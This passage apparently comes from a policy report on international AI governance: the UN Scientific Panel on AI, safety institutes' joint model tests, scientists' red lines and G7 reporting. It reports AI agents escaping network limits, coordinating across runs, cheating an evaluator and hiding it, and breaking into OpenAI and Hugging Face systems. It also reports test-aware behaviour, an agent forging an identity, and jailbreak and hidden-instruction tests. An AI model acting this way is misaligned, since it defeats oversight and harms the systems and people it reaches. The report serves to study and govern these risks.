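In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list of experts. Its representative called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not "attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The General Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay and the United States voting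 against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 countries did not vote.

The American objection fits the Panel poorly, because the Panel cannot regulate anything or even recommend regulation. It makes more sense as a worry that governments could use the Panel's findings to justify rules the United States does not want.

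The vote did not stop the Panel's work, and both American experts joined the Panel. But the United States, which has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's largest known AI clusters, has publicly rejected a body meant to give all governments the same facts. As with the missing American nominee to the Safety Report, the rejection gives China less reason to expect American officials to accept the Panel's warnings.

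Other governments supported the Panel but worried about its independence. Ukraine abstained because it believed the Russian nominee had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Britain urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion.

### A preliminary report in three months

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July. In between, members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. According to the Panel's *Preliminary Report* page, the central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities.

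Testing is part of the problem. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions meant to be hard for AI, had risen from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. The July figure was soon out of date, as Anthropic reported 74.2 per cent in November for its Claude Fable 5.2 model, using tools. AI companies design most of the safety tests for their own models and decide what to share with governments. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, so they may behave better during a test than afterwards.

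Another theme is the concentration of AI development. Companies produced 91 per cent of the notable new models of 2025, and nearly all the leading general-purpose models come from the United States or China. Most governments, including those of many rich countries, lack the technical staff to assess the most capable systems. Language adds to the inequality. A machine translation for patients who speak Tigrinya, a language of 7 to 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, wrongly described the intravenous antibiotics they had received as insecticides.

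The Panel also stresses that AI's effects depend on how people use it. In an experiment with almost a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot raised scores on maths practice by 48 per cent, but its users did worse on a later test without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127 per cent and reduced the later harm. Effects on jobs vary between countries too. One study found that employment among young Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 15 per cent relative to other workers, while a Danish study found almost no effect.

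Members said they did not know whether productivity gains on individual tasks would add up across an economy, or how much AI helps non-state groups develop biological weapons. They counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary codes, and found little evidence that any of them work.

The United Nations text also contains errors that suggest members had little time for checking, though they are trivial compared with the climate panel's glacier error. The reference list includes the 2026 Safety Report twice under different numbers. The summary compares jobs in 2018 with those in 1945, while the chapter on the economy compares them with 1940 and only for the United States. The Panel published the summary in all six official UN languages but the full report only in English and French, an awkward choice for a group that criticises AI developers for neglecting other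 languages.

Ho and colleagues hoped that an expert commission would build international consensus on AI's risks. The Panel could only begin that work in a three-month review, and its first full report is due in 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

### The evidence dilemma

Governments need evidence before they make major decisions about AI, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may be too late to prevent harm. The Panel calls this the "evidence dilemma", citing the Safety Report, which uses the same term. The Panel considers the problem serious but not insurmountable. It discusses better tests, monitoring of AI systems after their release, and deeper access for independent evaluators.

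Suppose early action costs *C* and would prevent a later loss of *L* if the danger is real. A government would need to know whether the probability of the danger is greater than *C*/*L*, because only then is early action worth its cost. If the loss would be 50 times the cost, the government should act when the probability is above 2 per cent.

The Panel gives no probability for the worst outcomes, because nobody has a reliable one. It could help by estimating what particular precautions would cost, or by publishing the range of its members' probability estimates. A government that thought the probability was between 5 and 30 per cent might not need a more exact figure. Neither step would break the rule against recommending policy, since governments would still decide how much a catastrophe matters to them.

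The resolution limits the Panel to existing research, which makes the dilemma harder to resolve. A literature review could not have exposed the illegal CFC-11 production, for example. The Panel can identify missing measurements, but it has no laboratory or monitoring network to make them.

The Panel's resolution also requires it to be policy-relevant but non-prescriptive, a rule the Panel doesn't always follow. Members wrote that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, are a change that "demands action". They also wrote that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and that a UN platform is "one promising option" for continuous talks between developers, governments and scientists. Ressa went further at the launch, warning that the forces driving AI forward "are not the forces that will deliver its benefits", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases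 preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

Another passage says that financing such as Guterres's proposed Global Fund on AI "may help" countries that lack computing power. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* objects that a country with its own data centres may still depend on NVIDIA's chips, Amazon's cloud services and OpenAI's models. The fund and the platform would both give the UN more to do, and UN staff support the Panel. There is no evidence that the staff influenced either passage, but governments had suggestions like these in mind when they tried to keep the UN out of the Panel's scientific work.

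### A brief on the Hugging Face breach

The resolution also lets the Panel publish thematic briefs between annual reports. The first concerned an incident at OpenAI. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No person directed the individual steps, according to the Panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

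The Panel published the brief on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. Members drew on disclosures by both companies, an investigation by the independent testing organisation METR, and wider research. They concluded that stopping this incident did not show that people could keep control of more capable agents. They did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was. They described practices that aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity already use, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, but made no recommendations.

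The Panel produced its brief quickly, assessing the incident about two months after it ended, while governments were still discussing it. This speed came with weaker quality control. Oweke notes that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and the Panel labelled this one an "advance unedited version".

The brief also relied on information that others chose to share. OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed what happened, and METR had investigated. The Panel cannot demand records from a company, so it might never learn of a similar incident if the company kept it quiet. The members pointed out that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. A shared reporting system would address that problem better than more briefs.

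Tucker, Dignum and Ericson argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (2026) that the Panel misdiagnosed the incident. In their view, the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. Developers gave them a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced few limits, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They think the Panel should have focused on OpenAI's security and legal liability, which would justify action without appealing to a disputed risk of catastrophe. They also object to language that treats AI output as a sign of intention, such as the statement that agents "willingly" gave up a reward to benefit the group.

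The criticism of the language is fair, even though the Panel explained that it used words like "goal" and "cheat" as shorthand. The claim that the Panel ignored the company's responsibility is less convincing. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), describes the immediate lesson as a failure of basic cybersecurity. The brief also discusses liability, including the difficulty of proving causation and of dealing with losses too large for one company to pay.

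The two explanations are compatible. A company can be negligent in training and containing an agent, and the agent can also behave in ways the company did not intend. But the emphasis matters for policy. If weak security was the whole problem, existing law and better engineering might be enough. If ordinary training methods produce agents that work around safeguards, the same thing could happen at a careful company, and governments would need to know more about the training.

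Two days after the brief came out, Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI and international security. That is impressive access for a seven-month-old body, but weak evidence of influence, because the incident was already well known. The resolution also limits the Panel to non-military uses of AI, so the Panel cannot assess many of the questions that most concern the Security Council.

### The Global Dialogue and the May 2027 deadline

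The Panel's main audience is the Global Dialogue, which met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegates had five days to read the preliminary report. Diplomats from small missions would have struggled to consult their ministries in that time, especially if they needed the full text in Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish.

The preliminary report gave the Dialogue a common starting point, but the Dialogue made no decision that the report could have changed. El Salvador and Estonia chaired the meeting, which produced a Co-Chairs' Summary that governments do not have to accept or act on. Even if the chairs repeated all the Panel's findings, that would be only the second level of influence, use in wording or agendas. It would also be hard to tell what the Panel had added, because the Safety Report had covered many of the same risks five months earlier. The Panel's more distinctive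 material is on languages, children's rights and the needs of developing countries.

The UN's telecommunications agency planned to hold the first meeting of a separate AI commission that same week, on 8 July. Its co-chairs were Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, and Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame. Common Dreams reported that Amazon's chief executive was also a member. Governments had tried to keep technology companies at a distance from the Panel, but the commission gave the companies' leaders another way to take part in the UN's work on AI.

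At the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, governments are due to agree on common understandings about priorities for international AI governance. The Panel's next annual report is supposed to inform that meeting, so the Panel will have a negotiated text to influence for the first time.

The Panel's influence on the negotiations will depend partly on timing. The High-level Advisory Body's final report came too late to change much in the Global Digital Compact. Negotiators will probably have settled most of the common understandings before they reach New York. If the Panel again publishes its report five days before the meeting, delegates may quote it in speeches without changing the text. A short brief early in 2027 on the points still under negotiation would probably have more effect. The Panel has already shown that it can write one in about two months.

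The common understandings may be vague. The United States opposes the process, and governments that want agreement will be tempted to leave out anything that requires a country to limit its AI development. The Panel could still help governments agree on incident reporting, which is easier to accept than a limit because each country learns from the others' accidents.

Guterres, the Panel's most prominent supporter, is stepping down after ten years as Secretary-General. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes his departure as a critical moment for AI governance. The current members can serve until February 2029, so his successor cannot quickly replace them. But the Panel's secretariat is under the Secretary-General's technology envoy, and a Secretary-General with other priorities could give it less staff and attention.

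### The interests of members and donors

Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in AI because many of the people who know most about advanced systems work for the companies that build them. Oweke counts four members of the UN Panel whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. He doubts that governments can fully protect the Panel from those companies' influence, and notes that some of the companies have been accused of suppressing their employees' unfavourable research.

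The Oxford proposal would have kept all four off the main committee but allowed them into working groups. The Panel includes them as full members. They bring knowledge that outsiders lack, and four people out of 40 cannot control a text that needs broad agreement, but they could still affect particular passages. For example, the report's section on open-source AI names models from Meta, Google and Russia's state-owned Sberbank. These are unsurprising examples, but readers cannot find out whether anyone with ties to the companies helped choose them.

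Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, criticise the Panel for publishing no declarations of its members' interests. They compare it with three other organisations. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of individual declarations, WHO discloses experts' interests before meetings, and the IPCC has a committee that reviews confidential forms. They recommend that the UN Panel adopt the most open of these models because AI companies have so much power.

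The Panel's donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money comes from the technology industry. The Panel did not say how much each gave, whether they gave money or services, or whether they attached conditions. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence that anyone has captured the Panel.

The Omidyar Network's investments make the question of conflicts of interest more pressing. The network announced in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic, according to a disclosure by The Guardian quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation. The Panel's report discusses Anthropic's Mythos model in detail, and its first brief examined a failure at OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors. In September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Panel had close ties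 to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts".

Some rules protect the Panel's independence. As UN experts, its members promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. The UN does not review or approve their findings, and the staff who help with drafting answer to the Panel on content. But these rules mainly prevent people from giving orders, and a donor can influence the Panel without giving any. For example, members who know who pays for their meetings may be slower to choose a subject that would embarrass the donor.

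Some interests are not financial. The Panel's *Panel Members* page lists Bengio as co-president of LawZero, his AI safety organisation. When the brief came out, he said the incident raised "serious questions" about how companies train AI agents. He may well be right, and his role at LawZero is public, but the finding also supports the case for LawZero's work. The Panel has not published a rule on whether a member in this position should lead the drafting.

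The UN Panel could follow the example of the ozone treaty's technology panel, whose members disclose their interests every year and can vote to exclude a colleague from a subject. This would cost the UN Panel very little and let it keep its company experts.

The Panel's dependence on a few donors is harder to fix. Tucker and colleagues suggest a pooled fund, so that nobody can connect one donor's money with a particular output. Governments would need to pay into it, and so far only three governments appear on the list of donors. Tucker and colleagues also want the Panel's secretariat to be separate from the UN's technology office, which has its own policy goals. Governments had hoped to draw on a wider group of UN agencies for the secretariat. Several of those agencies lent staff, but the technology office still coordinates the work.

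### Disagreement, company evidence and priorities

The resolution tasks the Panel with documenting scientific disagreement as well as consensus. The Panel's report represents a "broad consensus", and members do not have to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues complain that this approach plays down disputes among 40 experts from different regions and disciplines. They want the Panel to set out competing views and state how confident it is in each finding.

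The Panel reported some disagreements between published studies, including economic forecasts that range from tiny gains to a tenfold rise in output, but it did not reveal where its own members disagreed. A government cannot tell whether 38 members accepted the warning about loss of control or only 25. The Panel could record dissent in footnotes, as the Safety Report's rules allow, and adopt a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty like the climate panel's. Neither change would slow its work much.

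Tucker and colleagues also want published summaries of the Panel's discussions, which could make members less candid. The ozone technology panel meets without observers, partly so that its experts can speak freely about their industries. Scientists from countries with repressive governments would have even more reason to be careful if the Panel published who said what. A summary that explained the arguments without naming speakers would avoid most of the risk.

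The criticism about company evidence is harder to answer. The Panel warns that AI companies assess their own models, yet Tucker and colleagues point out that its claims about capabilities rely heavily on evidence from those companies or organisations close to them. For example, much of the Panel's account of the old software flaws that Mythos found comes from Anthropic, the model's developer. The research group Epoch AI had already reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, but could not establish how much better the model was at finding them in practice. The Panel could have included that qualification. It cannot avoid company evidence altogether, because outsiders have limited access to the most advanced models.

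Tucker and colleagues also argue that the Panel gives too much space to advanced AI and catastrophic risks, and too little to the everyday harms of existing systems. They suspect this reflects the research interests of the Panel's most prominent members. Dignum made a similar objection seven years earlier, when she opposed the section on long-term risks in the EU's ethics guidelines. The preliminary report does cover discrimination, children's safety, surveillance and neglected languages at some length. The first brief was on loss of control, though in July the Panel had listed child safety and the environment among its planned subjects.

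An unexpected incident was a good reason to change the order, and the Panel could easily have said so and explained how it would choose the next subject. Salvaggio's complaint that the Panel's definition of AI hides human responsibility is also about emphasis, and members could answer it by naming the companies' decisions more consistently.

Finally, Tucker and colleagues think the Panel undervalued rules already in force, including China's rules on algorithms and the EU's AI Act, and that this could encourage governments to intervene arbitrarily. Their example is from June 2026, when the US Commerce Department made Anthropic disable two models worldwide for 18 days and then reversed the decision. The Panel had not yet published anything, so it did not cause this. The Panel also had little evidence for praising the AI Act, because the EU had postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk systems.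 China's rules have been in force longer, and a future brief could usefully compare what they changed.

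## Joint model tests and researchers' consensus statements

The UN Panel can review only what others have measured. Some governments have institutes whose experts test AI models themselves, and in November 2024 these institutes formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

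### Three joint tests

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Four unnamed models |
| Tasks | School maths, reading and a multilingual test | Requests for harmful help; hacking exercises | Fraud and data leaks by AI agents; hacking exercises |
| Languages | 14 in the multilingual test | 10 | 9 |
| Participants | United States, Britain and Singapore | All ten members, with the United States helping only to analyse the hacking results | All except the United States |

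To find out whether different institutes would get the same score for the same model, the network first used easy, well-known tests. The scores differed. On school maths problems, Singapore's institute scored Meta's Llama model at 89.9 per cent and the American institute at 96.4, although both had given it the same eight worked examples. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the teams compared code and records and traced the gap to differences in how the software picked the final answer out of each response and in how much text the model could write. Singapore's score rose to 96.2 after the corrections. Britain's institute scored the model at 94.8.

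On the reading test, the American team scored Llama at 82.7, Singapore's at 77.5 and Britain's at 73.3, though none of them had made a mistake. The Americans had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining their instructions. If governments had agreed to restrict any model that scored above 80, Llama would have been restricted based on the American result but not the other two.

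The next exercise tested safeguards. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property, including attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules (jailbreaks). A separate AI model graded the answers, and people who knew each language checked the grades. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that one model answered acceptably 85 per cent of the time on average and the other 74 per cent. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English. Against jailbreaks in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model answered acceptably only about half the time.

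The automated grader's ratings differed from those of human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. In many of these cases, the model had begun with a warning and then given harmful help. One prompt was about DNA testing a lock of hair from a named man. The grader accepted the answer because it contained a warning, but the human reviewer thought it encouraged the test. Reviewers also needed local knowledge to judge the answers. Canada's reviewers assessed the Cantonese answers as if they were for immigrants from Hong Kong in Canada, and found that some prompts meant to test malicious use no longer did so.

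Britain led the hacking exercises, in which members agreed on software and prompts beforehand. This saved them time reconciling their results, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

In July 2025 the network tested two models as agents. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's private data to a stranger. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report average pass rates of about 46 per cent for one model and 23 per cent for the other, far lower than in the earlier test of chatbots. They suggest that agents may be harder to make safe.

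Those figures understate how safe the agents were, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not use its tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks. Some agents noticed that the test was a simulation. One created a fake identity and applied for a social security number with it, then advised using such simulations "responsibly and ethically". This does not show whether it would have done the same with a real application. The two automated graders disagreed with people on 15 to 41 per cent of the results, depending on the language.

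Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office also ran two sets of hacking puzzles, changing one setting at a time. They used American software for one set, although the United States did not take part. Most settings made little difference. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool had no significant effect, and doubling the amount of text a model could process barely helped. Repeating the test mattered more, because on the easier set each model solved about half the puzzles on some attempts but not on others. Five attempts per puzzle were enough, since the uncertainty hardly fell after that. This is useful to testing teams with small budgets, though more capable agents may make better use of extra time and text.

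These exercises mainly informed the institutes' choice of methods, and none contributed to a decision about a particular model. The network warned that its February 2025 results did not indicate whether any system was unsafe or fit for release. The models it named were already available for anyone to download, so their developers could not have withdrawn them. The American and British institutes came closer to a release decision in late 2024 when, working outside the network, they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

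### From safety to measurement

In December 2025 the network met in San Diego and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* links the change to public trust and the adoption of AI. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the United States takes part because it wants testing practices that promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". The network's tests had always been about methods, so the new name did not mark a large change in its work.

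In February 2026 the network published eight points of agreement, including that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start and report how uncertain their results are. Members had not agreed on how much testers should disclose about dangerous capabilities, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

The first detailed guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), followed in July, when members met in Seoul. It is for independent testers who use existing tests. It resolves the disagreement over the reading test by advising evaluators to always score answers in the same way, but allowing them to prompt models differently to measure each model's best performance. It also advises them to check automated grading against human judgement on a sample of answers. Both rules fit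 what members had learned from the joint tests. But the guidance builds on an American draft, so members would probably have adopted similar rules without those tests.

The document does not cover agents, attempts to break safeguards, how likely a model is to misbehave, whether it helps people do things they otherwise could not, or how to interpret results. Governments would need most of this to enforce a limit on dangerous AI. Starting with simple tests is defensible, since the seismic experts in Geneva also began with basic readings, but AI models are changing much faster than what those experts measured. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network plans to work on agents next.

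The guidance could affect companies through EU law. The AI Act's code of practice calls for developers of the most capable models to run valid and reproducible tests. If the AI Office used the network's guidance to judge those tests, developers would have a reason to follow it.

China is not a member of the network. In July 2026 a Chinese state research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their resources for evaluating AI models, which could produce a rival set of methods. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) proposes a common UN framework for testing advanced models, which regulators would develop with the UN Panel. The framework would include China, but the UN gave the Dialogue no new regular funding. Repeating the 2024 maths test with a Chinese institute would be a cheaper start. The original took about two months. It used a public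 model, so a repeat would not require either side to reveal secrets.

### Agreements between Chinese and Western scientists

Senior scientists from China and the West already meet without a government mandate at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in England in October 2023. They discuss extreme risks for a few days and sign a short statement. The signatories have included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. In the first statement, researchers asked developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety.

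In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed five red lines. Under these, no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, seek undue power, substantially help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or consistently deceive its developers or regulators about these abilities. At later meetings, they called for ways to enforce such limits. In Shanghai in July 2025, they said that developers should show the authorities that a powerful system is safe before deploying it, and that governments should agree on red lines that others can verify.

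Some of the Beijing wording closely resembles the statement ministers issued at the Seoul summit two months later, which listed AI systems replicating "without explicit human approval or permission" among severe risks. This could be the second level of influence, use in wording, but researchers had been testing models for autonomous replication since 2023, so both texts may have drawn on that work. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) counts 27 countries and the EU as signatories of the Seoul statement. China did not sign it, although Chinese scientists had helped to write the Beijing red lines.

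The meetings probably matter more for what scientists tell officials at home than for the statements they produce. An American official who hears that leading Chinese researchers also fear losing control of AI has slightly more reason to believe that China might accept a limit, though the researchers cannot speak for their government.

The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is less demanding. It came out of an April 2025 meeting in Singapore of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Tsinghua University. Singapore's government hosted the meeting, and two people who worked on the network's joint tests helped organise it. Participants divided safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. They argued that even rivals would benefit from sharing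 some of this work, such as methods for verifying that others are keeping an agreement.

The *Singapore Consensus* lists research priorities that could inform funding decisions, but there is little public sign that any government has changed its research budget because of it, and funders already had similar lists. A joint call for proposals from two or more governments on one of its topics would be more useful.

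In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, many of them AI researchers, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN Panel, announced it at the UN General Assembly. As of early December 2026, governments had reached no such agreement, and none had accepted the deadline.

### The G7 reporting framework

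The G7 has asked companies to describe what they do about AI risks. Under Japan's presidency in 2023, it began the Hiroshima AI Process and agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD then turned the code into a questionnaire, which opened in February 2025. Twenty organisations answered in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese companies, but no Chinese developers.

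The questionnaire has seven sections, on subjects such as finding risks, handling incidents and labelling AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers, so readers can check, for example, whether two companies both use outside testers. But they can't tell whose testers are better, because companies answer in their own words and nobody audits the answers. In a July 2026 discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, participants still complained that outsiders could see little of how leading developers manage risks internally.

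The framework was updated in May 2026, around the time of a meeting of G7 digital ministers. It now draws on more data sources, and its supporters are encouraging wider use of the OECD's system for classifying incidents. A month later, G7 leaders met in Évian, France, and adopted nine declarations without mentioning the Hiroshima process.

The leaders gave no public reason. France had chosen other themes, including child safety and supply chains, and leaders discussed regulation with the heads of AI companies over lunch. They may have thought a revised questionnaire was too technical for a summit, or wanted to avoid a dispute with the United States over AI safety. The framework can continue without their support, but public attention from leaders is one of the few reasons companies have to report.

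No decision currently depends on the reports. Regulators could change this by accepting them as part of what the law requires. California already makes large developers publish safety frameworks, and the EU's code asks for similar documents. Companies would probably welcome filling in one form instead of three, and regulators could insist on comparable answers in return.

### Proposals that nobody has tried at scale

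Bommasani wants the NeurIPS conference to lead efforts to build scientific consensus on AI policy, partly because of its reach. More than 16,000 people attended in 2024, and it already runs a large online system for reviewing papers. He thinks the Safety Report's team has enough to do and that the AI summits are too political for scientists to reach agreement there. He also warns that several parallel attempts at consensus could fragment the field. The UN has created its Panel since he wrote the proposal, so that warning now applies more to his own plan.

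NeurIPS relies heavily on AI companies for money. Bommasani would manage this conflict of interest much as the conference handles conflicts in reviewing papers. But a reviewer can avoid a colleague's paper, whereas an AI company's employee has an interest in almost every question of AI policy.

No government is waiting for a conference's answer, either. A conference would do best to take narrow technical questions from procedures already under way, such as whether hidden marks in AI-generated text survive rewording. Regulators need to know this because EU law requires AI-generated text to be detectable. The institutes' network could supply the questions, since it held its San Diego meeting alongside NeurIPS.

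It is clearer who uses risk models. The EU's code calls for developers of the most capable AI to model severe risks with "state of the art" methods, but does not define them. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts and found no agreement on what those methods are. Nuclear engineers break an accident down into component failures and estimate the probability of each. This is harder for AI because nobody can list all the ways a general-purpose system might fail.

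One approach is to build scenarios and estimate how likely each one is. Another is to use a Bayesian network, which shows how the probability of one event depends on others. Suppose a cyberattack has two stages, and each succeeds 10 per cent of the time. If the stages are independent, the whole attack succeeds 1 per cent of the time. But if attackers who get through the first stage have a 60 per cent chance of getting through the second, it succeeds 6 per cent of the time.

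An international body could ask several teams to model the same scenario independently and then combine their results, as climate scientists do. The method of combining them can change the decision. Suppose three teams put the yearly probability of a disaster at 0.5, 1 and 8 per cent, and precautions are worthwhile above 2 per cent. The average, about 3.2 per cent, is above that threshold, but the middle estimate, 1 per cent, is below it. The average is the right choice if all three models deserve equal trust, though one extreme model can dominate it. The body should therefore choose its method before seeing the results. It should also check that the teams are independent, because three models built on the same few experts' guesses are little better than one.

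The institutes' network has not decided whether evaluators should use risk models. To learn what to test next, the institutes could run a first trial on one type of cyberattack and look for the stage on which the teams disagree most.

Shared incident data would improve such models and could lead to quicker decisions, such as whether to fix a safeguard or warn users. California's law requires developers to report incidents in four categories of risk, and the state has worked with New York on a common definition. Without a common definition, governments cannot combine their figures. They would also need to know how many people use each system. A developer with 40 incidents and 8 million users has half the incident rate of one with 10 incidents and 1 million users. Even then, a low rate might only mean that a company was bad at noticing incidents.

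Participants in the July 2026 discussion doubted that the UN would achieve much without cooperation between the United States and China on specific issues, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models. Developers cannot recall these models, so an early warning would help both countries, whichever one the model came from.
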